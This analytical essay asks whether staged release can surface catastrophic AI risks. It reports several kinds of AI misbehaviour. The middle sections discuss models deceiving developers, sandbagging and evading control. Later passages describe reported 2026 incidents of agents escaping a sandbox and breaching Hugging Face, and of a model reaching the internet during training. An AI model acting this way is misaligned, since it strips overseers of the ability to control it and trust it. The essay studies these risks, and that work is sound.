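# Whether iterative release is adequate for evaluating catastrophic risk from AI models

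## How software is released in steps, and what makes a risk catastrophic

Iterative deployment means releasing an AI model in stages, to a few people first and then to more, and using what the developer learns from real use to fix that model and prepare the next. The practice comes from ordinary online software, where it works well. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a safety principle. Critics doubt that it is an adequate safeguard against the worst harms to which a model might contribute, such as a pandemic started with a model's help or an attack on a power grid that no person ordered.

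Developers also run pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before a given group of users gets access. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk without removing the capability, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. The disagreement is about what can wait until after release, and for which risks.

### How an online service ships a change

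Suppose a company wants to change the page where customers look up prices. Its engineers run automated tests and then try the new version themselves. Schaevitz (2017), in conference slides on rollouts, listed the usual testers in order: the team that wrote the change, other staff, trusted outsiders, people on the free plan, and paying customers. Schaevitz estimated the harm from a fault as roughly the number of users affected times the severity of the disruption, so it makes sense to start with small groups that will tolerate problems.

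Engineers then test the change on real traffic, a stage that Google calls canarying. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guidance for reliability engineers, defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. In this A/B test, a small part of the service (the canary) runs the new version while the rest (the control) runs the old one, and the engineers compare the two over the same hours. They run both versions at once because people use a service differently on a Monday and a Sunday, so a before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of the day from the effect of the new software.

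In an example from Google, a new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If the company sends it only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%. Harm is proportional to exposure and stops when engineers withdraw the version. But an overall error rate of 1% can be mistaken for ordinary noise, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version to see the 20% failure rate.

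Companies also have to choose what to measure. Google recommends a handful of measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that track problems a user would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Companies also use error reports, complaints and ratings from users, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers. If the new version does clearly worse, the company performs a rollback, often automatically, by withdrawing the release or restoring an earlier one. Engineers at Google Cloud consider no rollout good unless a rollback is ready. If the new version does well enough, the company releases it to more people. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes new server software going to a few machines in one data centre, then to all the machines there, then to the whole world, with a period of observation at each step. Companies can also release single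 features in steps using switches known as feature flags, typically starting with between 1 and 10% of users. Google has made as many as 70 launches in a week using staged releases.

Releasing software in steps assumes that failures are visible, small and repairable. A failed request produces an error code in a log within seconds. A fault that reaches 5% of the traffic does about 5% of the damage it would do if it reached all of it. Engineers can restore the service by going back to the previous version. Google's engineers can even plan for failure. They set a reliability target below 100% and treat the gap as an allowance, called the "error budget", part of which they use to try out new releases. With a target of 99.9%, for instance, one request in a thousand can fail.

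The assumption does not hold for every incident. A footnote to the worked example in Google's own guidance excludes incidents such as data leaks, presumably because a rollback may stop a leak but cannot recover the data. Before Android, Google could repair its email service within hours or days by sending new code to people's browsers. It could not repair software on phones this way, so the launch team brought in specialists and reconsidered its checklist. Each question on that checklist needs a justification, ideally a previous launch disaster. This rule is sensible for a company that launches constantly and survives its disasters, but it does not help with a disaster that must not happen even once.

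The A/B test is also limited because it only shows whether the new version is worse than the old one. Both versions can go wrong together, so Google advises engineers to check absolute measures as well. An AI model may likewise be dangerous even if it is no more dangerous than its predecessor.

### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties, that no later fix to the product can undo. The numbers that legislators and companies have put on this scale differ considerably.

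The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law for developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its threshold is a single incident in which such a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. The risk must be foreseeable, and the model must have done one of the following:

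- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information does not count if people could get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion reflects a concern with uplift, the researchers' term for how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with their other means.

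The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher bar. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An unsupervised AI cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property would be catastrophic under California's definition but would fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI said it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms. The December 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but described the human toll less precisely, as severe harm to or the death of "many individuals".

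Whether a company can learn about a risk from release depends on how quickly the harm occurs and whether it can be reversed, as well as on its size. OpenAI added speed and permanence to its risk framework in the 2025 revision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability now counted only if its danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. If harm is immediate or irreversible, a company cannot rely on releasing a model and fixing problems afterward. How a company classifies a risk can also determine when it looks for evidence. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, under the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and turned instead to usage rules and monitoring after release.

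OpenAI's document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on severe risks that sets out thresholds, tests and required safeguards. The main element of such a framework is the capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such policies at twelve companies. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a deployment. California's law requires the larger frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

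These documents change often, so any particular threshold may not last long. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards. OpenAI (2026) added a separate document in May, built on its Preparedness Framework, to align its practices with the Californian and European rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

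An AI model can lead to a catastrophe in two main ways. In misuse, a person uses the model to do harm. In loss of control, the model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot readily stop it. The Californian clause on weapons describes misuse and the clause on evasion describes loss of control, while an unsupervised cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person set the goal. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its framework around the same two risks. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025, lists misuse and misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent) and adds societal disruption, such as rising inequality. Such disruption may be grave, but it rarely happens as a single incident.

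The two routes cause different problems for the software method. A user who has just obtained working instructions for a pathogen will not report an error, and the session would score well on any measure of user satisfaction. A model that evades its developer's control may tamper with the records the developer would check for signs of evasion.

### From software practice to safety doctrine

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, but declined to release it in full for fear of misuse. Nolan (2025) describes the staged release that followed in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. A few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration, then OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Many academics thought the fears were overblown,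 and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model itself, so anyone with a copy could keep it. Releasing it in stages gave OpenAI time to observe the effects, but no way to withdraw a version it had already released.

That changed in 2020, when OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the company's own computers. As with other online services, the company could now observe how people used the model, cut off a customer, replace the model, or roll back to an earlier version. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, extended this arrangement to anyone with a web browser.

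OpenAI's documents show how iterative deployment went from an engineering habit to a safety doctrine. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first Preparedness Framework by claiming that practical experience with iterative deployment had improved its safety infrastructure, then immediately turned to catastrophic risk. In its March 2025 statement, OpenAI made iterative deployment a principle. It wrote that it used to expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that does cognitive tasks at least as well as a person) to arrive in one jump, but now expected a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

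OpenAI gave three purposes for iterative release, which were to learn about safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits into people's hands. Only the first produces evidence about risk, so a company could have excellent reasons to release a model based on the other two and still not know whether it was dangerous. OpenAI's statement also includes reservations that its critics tend to overlook. OpenAI said it assessed models both before and after deployment, and called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had produced. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 each move from research to internal and then external use required a safety review.

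The sharpest objection came from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, praised most of the statement but disputed this explanation. "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step," he wrote, and none of it depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He considered the release an early case of iterative deployment. Nolan's account supports him that the release was incremental. On the motive, there are only the conflicting accounts of Brundage and OpenAI, and the company did not answer Nolan's request for comment.

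Brundage feared that the revised history of the 2019 GPT-2 decision would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to hold a model back would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping". GPT-2's harmless outcome does not show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew the outcome when they had to decide. OpenAI can fairly reply that GPT-2 turned out to be a weak model, and that a company learns slowly if it treats every weak model as dangerous. The burden of proof hardly matters for a change to a price page, because the evidence arrives within minutes, but under the rule Brundage described, the evidence needed to hold back a catastrophically dangerous model might not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

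Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. Some of OpenAI's new systems, he said, might differ a great deal from their predecessors. Google's engineers also insist on small, self-contained changes, because these are easy to roll back. A newly trained model can change thousands of behaviours at once, and nobody has a complete list of the changes.

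Neither side's general argument settles what to do about a particular model, so it is more useful to take one risk at a time and ask what evidence release can provide, how soon, and with how much harm if the answer is bad. For the faulty price page, release provides an error rate within minutes, while affecting 1% of requests. For a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, release provides little evidence beyond the absence of an attack. That absence could mean that the model gives no real help, or that nobody with the intent has tried it yet. A clear answer might take years, and if it is bad, it comes in the form of an attack.

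## Deciding which risks can be left to learning after release

Defenders of iterative deployment argue that if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, most of its faults will resemble ones developers have already seen, so a company that studies its current model in use will be better prepared for the next. Critics answer that this reasoning fails for the most important problems. Together, the two arguments give developers a way to decide which risks can wait until after release.

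### The case for learning from use

The argument in OpenAI's 2025 principles rests on the company no longer expecting AGI to arrive in one jump. If AGI did arrive that way, a developer could learn little from the use of earlier systems and could only practise for the jump by treating each weak system with far more caution than its apparent power calls for. If progress is steady, lessons carry over from one system to the next, and deployment, OpenAI wrote, "aids rather than opposes safety". According to OpenAI, people who expected a jump thought the launch of ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as an opportunity to learn.

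Companies also cannot foresee everything people will do with a model. The best historical evidence is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which describes nearly two years of GPT-3 in use. OpenAI had long worried about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It designed its rules and detection systems around misleading political content and around malware written with Codex, its programming model. It then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

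OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce as a safeguard, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it ran a pilot with longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which can draw attention to misleading content, were the greater risk. A laboratory would have struggled to learn this on its own, because it depended on what spammers and propagandists wanted.

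This is good evidence for learning from release, but GPT-3 was a weak model, and the misuse was frequent and mostly petty. The hundreds of actors were also only the ones OpenAI caught, and the company asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. Miles Brundage, the first-named author, criticised OpenAI's version of the GPT-2 story three years later. His positions are consistent, because a company can learn a great deal from releasing weak models and still owe people evidence before it releases a dangerous one.

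The rest of the case for iterative release is that it lets people outside the company get used to new capabilities gradually. For example, a school that has seen a chatbot write a passable essay can change its exams before a better chatbot is released.

OpenAI's principles do not rely on release alone. OpenAI warned against assuming that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems by default. It said that when it could not observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it would look for chances to study that behaviour by testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities. Such tests depend on developers knowing which behaviours to look for.

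### How trial and error can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that in most technical fields, people can try a design, see what goes wrong, and repeat until it works. If they can handle AI this way, he argues, humanity probably survives, because somebody will see each problem and fix it. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore mostly ones in which this process fails, so researchers should concentrate on those. His argument is a reason to look for danger in those worlds, but it doesn't establish how probable the danger is.

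Wentworth names two familiar ways the loop can fail. AI capabilities might leap suddenly, so whoever builds the first system after the leap has to get it right on the first try. Or a system might behave well to deceive its developers, so they learn nothing by watching it. He thinks neither is among the most robust causes of failure, and he spends most of the essay on simpler ones.

People can hide problems without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop writing code that reports errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, or more. He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they like, has the same flaw. It fixes some faults,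 but it also favours any fault that the judges consistently overlook. This can happen even if the model is not clever and does not intend to deceive anyone. A company that keeps training until it sees no more problems may only have made the remaining ones harder to see.

Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He agrees that people hide problems, and adds that the public often learns of them only after a disaster. He argues that humanity survived because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

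Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner puts the plans online. The design can easily be turned into a bomb, and the model would have confirmed this, but nobody thought to ask. Further tests of the generator as a power source would not have revealed the danger. Once millions of people have the plans, one of them will discover that the design can be used this way.

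A developer could ask an AI system which questions to ask, but Wentworth doubts that this solves the problem. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode. Another says that the mixing is a ritual that lets the enemy see distant places. To tell who is right, the lord would need to know chemistry he has never learned, or mix the ingredients himself on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. Relying on human experts is similarly difficult, because people who know little about a field cannot easily tell good practitioners from bad ones.

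Evidence can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly and would have done well in a laboratory test. The harm to people's minds showed only after decades of widespread use. Finally, trial and error improves whatever people measure, which may not be what they want. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is quick and easy to measure, but nobody can learn that way whether Bob should vote for her.

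Apart from leaded petrol, these examples are thought experiments, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is a partial answer to them. OpenAI had given little thought to medical spam until it saw people using the model for it. Wentworth agrees that observation can draw attention to a neglected problem, provided that the failure happens during the trial. Spammers turned up within two years of GPT-3's launch, but the first person to turn a garage generator into a bomb might do so only after the plans had reached everyone.

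### Whether there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, goes further and argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. If they fail, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the idea to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A model could reach that point before a product launch, during internal deployment, when only the developer's own staff and systems are using it.

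Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but he doubts that it will carry over to more capable ones. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its failures are survivable, so its good behaviour has to extend to dangerous conditions it has never met. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all, and others may come back after a fix that seemed to work. Yudkowsky gives deception as an example. If it first appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half of them would appear only after systems had begun to deceive the people studying them. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict every dangerous one, reproduce it accurately, and find a solution that still held in the more capable system.

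In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. He objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He argues that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures and can study deception before it becomes lethal. If they solve deception, they can then study the problems it would have concealed. He also expects capability to grow gradually, with training continuing throughout, so that a system never has to make one drastic leap from safe to dangerous conditions.

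Others have made similar replies. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later post on the dispute, quotes a comment by Sam Marks that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower and the conditions are similar enough. Whether this works for AI depends largely on how similar weaker systems are to stronger ones. OpenAI has become more guarded about this. In The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the company is quoted citing the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) are hard to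 make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Christiano's reply is less helpful to a company that relies on its customers for evidence. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and so will not have to solve it until it is too late. The learning he defends comes mostly from deliberate experiments, not from sales or satisfied users.

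Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, goes through Wentworth's list using an imaginary AI called Yunna. She is about as intelligent as a gifted human, runs as thousands of cooperating copies, and has been through training to make her corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct her or shut her down. Harms gives her developers every advantage. They can read her reasoning, specialists examine her internal workings, and a wise and cautious man is in charge. Harms then groups the obstacles into three and guesses at the chance that each one ends in disaster:

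- 25% for a sudden jump in capability;
- 50% for deception and hidden problems;
- 70% for confusion about what the developers want and how to measure it.

If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30, or about 11%. Harms describes the numbers as thinking out loud, and says that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether the attempt is certain to fail. Even under such generous conditions, an 11% chance would not justify a release.

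Their exchange afterwards is more useful than the number for judging releases. Wentworth objected that training can reward a model for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for bad intentions, but cannot directly reward it for doing so, and that the pretence may be easier to learn. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher cannot see into a student's head, but can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth answered that people who replace a hard measurement with an easy one usually misunderstand what they are measuring. He said some fields avoid the problem through market feedback, which works if enough customers can recognise a fault when they meet it. That feedback can catch a fault such as a price page that fails to load, but customers can hardly tell when a model has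 given a stranger accurate advice on weapons.

### Six conditions

Both sides describe successful trial and error in the same way. Somebody sees a failure, works out its cause, and repairs it in time to try again. A developer can therefore leave a risk to learning after release only if the failure meets six conditions:

1. It happens often enough to show up among the people who have access. A clean record says little about a failure that would be rare anyway, and the arithmetic of rare events is demanding.
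2. Somebody notices it. Wentworth's executive had plenty of failures and a dashboard that did not show them.
3. Investigators can trace it to the model. Otherwise they will see harm in the world and not know what to fix.
4. The harm is bounded, so that even the worst single failure during the trial is tolerable. Giving a model to 5% of users limits the total damage only if each failure is small.
5. The harm is reversible. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm but may do nothing for people it has already hurt.
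6. The evidence arrives before exposure grows. Leaded petrol failed this condition, because drivers everywhere were burning it before the damage was clear.

If a failure is too rare, too well hidden or impossible to trace, release provides no useful evidence about it. If the harm is unbounded or permanent, the evidence comes only through unacceptable damage. A risk with any one of these features needs some other protection before release, such as evaluation, a safeguard or restricted access.

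### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI already makes a similar division. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives its closest attention to a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm;
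- severe: a plausible scenario ends in casualties or losses above OpenAI's bar;
- net new: without frontier AI, people could not cause the same outcome at that scale or cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has occurred.

OpenAI's 2025 framework set two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development. In a footnote, OpenAI called past deployment an important source of information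 about existing risks but said that new risks may require safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The framework's 2023 version praised iterative deployment but also called for "proactive, science-based determinations" of when to proceed.

OpenAI, the company most closely associated with iterative deployment, therefore has a written policy of not relying on it for the gravest risks. It followed that policy in August 2026 with a forthcoming model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded before releasing the model that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations.

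OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion corresponds roughly to the conditions on bounds, reversibility and timing, but none of its criteria cover whether anyone would notice a failure or trace it to the model. A slow, inconspicuous harm could therefore escape close tracking and also be hard to discover through release. Requiring a risk to be measurable has a similar effect. OpenAI placed long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without human direction) and sandbagging (underperforming on tests) in a separate group of research categories, some of which needed more study before it could measure them rigorously. Users would struggle to detect either one. OpenAI did list precautions for these categories, such as assuming the worst plausible test result if a model may be sandbagging.

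Persuasion shows how much the decision to exclude a risk can depend on the wording of the criteria. OpenAI excluded persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions at the level of society. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical reason for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought it reasonable to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But he argued that persuasion could easily be impossible to stop or undo once it had begun, and that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control alongside those for cyberattacks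 and weapons.

### Applying the conditions

For a model that a company runs on its own computers, the six conditions give roughly these answers:

| Risk | Often enough? | Noticed? | Traceable? | Bounded? | Reversible? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering advice | Yes | Partly, since users may enjoy it | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes, if the developer looks for it |
| Help with fraud | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | For each victim, yes | Partly | Usually |
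| Live cyberattack | Rarely, for severe attacks | Often, but perhaps late | With difficulty | No | Partly | Unlikely |
| Help with a pathogen | No | Perhaps only after an outbreak | With great difficulty | No | No | No |
| Stolen weights | No | Perhaps never | The theft perhaps, later uses hardly | No | No | No |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Small cases, yes | With monitoring | With intact logs | Depends on its permissions | Depends on the action | Depends on speed of response |

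Flattering advice is the risk most like the faulty price page, because a model that praises bad plans will do it in thousands of conversations, which a developer can compare with the previous version's. But the developer may not notice the problem, because people like praise and may rate it highly. OpenAI rolled back a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. The harm is also not always small, since a person in a mental health crisis may act on bad advice.

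Fraud resembles the misuse that OpenAI found with GPT-3. Fraudsters do not report themselves, but they return often, and their accounts leave patterns. Any one scam does limited damage, so the total harm depends on the number of scams, which a company can limit while it learns. With GPT-3, OpenAI set quotas and rate limits and reviewed what customers intended to build. Fraud can therefore be managed through release, but safeguards should already be in place because some victims will not get their money back.

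A cyberattack can cause severe harm the first time it succeeds. A model at OpenAI's High threshold might automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The victim may notice the damage without knowing that an AI model was involved. The harm can also spread to people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Restoring computers from backups will not recover stolen secrets.

The risk that a model helps someone create a pathogen meets none of the conditions for leaving it to learning after release, so the evidence has to come from tests before release. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives meaningful help that enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat. At the Critical threshold, a model might help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI says such a threat could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few safeguards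 against it.

Someone can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, before the model is released. The thief can then run the copy where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to remove refusals. The developer can withdraw its own service but not the copy, and the same is true when a company deliberately publishes weights. Security therefore has to be good enough during development.

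An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Whether the risk of an agent exceeding its authority can be left to learning after release depends on how the developer has set the agent up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), the system raised an alert in the replay about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That would have been ample time to intervene, although catching a known incident in a replay is easier than catching a new one.

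In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a control that halts further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

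Those 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. In September, up to 18 minutes could have passed before anyone started to look, long enough for an agent to do a great deal. Even a quick stop does not recall data that the agent has already sent. If an agent can spend $50 and edit files that have backups, its developer can reasonably learn from its mistakes after release. If the agent can also delete the backups, the developer needs to know before release that it will not.

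## Calculating what a clean record of use can prove

Suppose a developer releases a new model to a small share of its customers for a week and nothing terrible happens. How much this proves depends on how many times they used the model and how rare the harm would be. A short calculation shows that trouble-free use is good evidence against common faults but very weak evidence against catastrophic risk.

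### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one use of the model leads to the harm. Suppose that uses are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single use does not lead to the harm is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n uses does is (1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

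(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. The upper bound on the rate per use is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Surgeons face this problem with complications they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1 in 100. Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

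Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, which would depend on what else people know about the system. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower, or zero.

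### A service with a billion uses a day

If a service handles 1 billion uses a day and its developer sends 1% of them to a new model for a week, the model gets 70 million uses. If the developer finds no case of the harm, the upper bound on the harm's rate is 3 divided by 70 million, or about 4.3 in 100 million uses. The full service handles 365 billion uses a year, so a rate at that bound would produce about 15,600 events a year.

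Longer clean records give these bounds:

| Clean record | Number of uses | Upper bound on the rate | Events a year at that rate, at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week at 1% of traffic | 70 million | 4.3 in 100 million | 15,600 |
| 1 week at full scale | 7 billion | 4.3 in 10 billion | 156 |
| 1 year at full scale | 365 billion | 8.2 in 1 trillion | 3 |
| 300 years at full scale | 110 trillion | 2.7 in 100 trillion | 0.01 |

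The pilot is excellent for finding common faults. If the new model gave a particular kind of harmful answer once in a million uses, the developer could expect about 70 cases in the first week. A week with none would practically rule out a fault that common.

For a catastrophe, the developer needs a much lower bound. At full scale, the bound on events per year is 3 divided by the number of clean years, however much traffic the service has. This is because a service with ten times as many uses produces evidence ten times as fast but also has ten times as many chances to cause harm. Lowering the bound to 0.01 events a year, or one a century, takes 300 clean years at full scale, or 30,000 at 1% of traffic.

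The test would also expose people to the catastrophes it is meant to rule out. If the true rate were one catastrophe a century, 300 years of traffic would include three on average, and the developer would have only a 5% chance of a clean record.

### Why real use proves less

So far the calculation has treated the pilot as 70 million independent trials, but the danger of misuse depends mostly on who is asking. Suppose one user in 10 million has the skill and intent to cause mass casualties with a model's help, and the pilot's traffic comes from 100,000 heavy users who each send 100 requests a day. The chance that the pilot includes even one such attacker is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the record on this kind of misuse would be clean however dangerous the model was. If the service later reaches 100 million people, about ten of them will be such attackers.

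Counting users instead of requests gives a more realistic bound. If 100,000 people have used a model and none has caused harm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the share of users who would cause harm. A developer therefore could not rule out 3,000 harmful users among 100 million.

Pilot users may also differ from the public, especially if the developer picked them because it trusts them. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers had no method for predicting from failures in one setting how often the software would fail in another.

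Harm can take months to appear. A person who got useful advice about a pathogen during the pilot would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. If that takes six months, a clean record contains no information about the most recent six months of use. After a clean year at full scale, only the first half of the traffic counts, and the bound doubles from 3 events a year to 6.

The developer may also miss harm that has already happened. When a study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied for how long. A developer can adjust the formula for how thoroughly it looked. If it would notice only one event in ten, the bound is ten times higher, rising from 15,600 events a year to 156,000.

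Uses are not independent either. One customer's program may send the same prompt thousands of times, and together those requests provide little more evidence than a single trial. Failures can also come in bursts. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, thousands of people can try it the same day. A clean record from before the jailbreak is a poor predictor of how often the model will fail afterward.

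Finally, developers keep changing their models. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the engineers tested the version of the software that the claim covers. Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months and restarts the count each time. Even with a perfect record at full scale, the upper bound on its rate never falls below 12 events a year. If harm takes six months to appear, the developer replaces each model before any evidence about it arrives.

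When a new version differs only slightly from the old one, a developer can reasonably argue that some of the evidence should carry over. Zhao and colleagues extend their statistics to such cases by asking assessors to state what they know about how the old and new failure rates are related. The developer has to support that statement with evidence other than the clean record.

### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

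Engineers faced these difficulties long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

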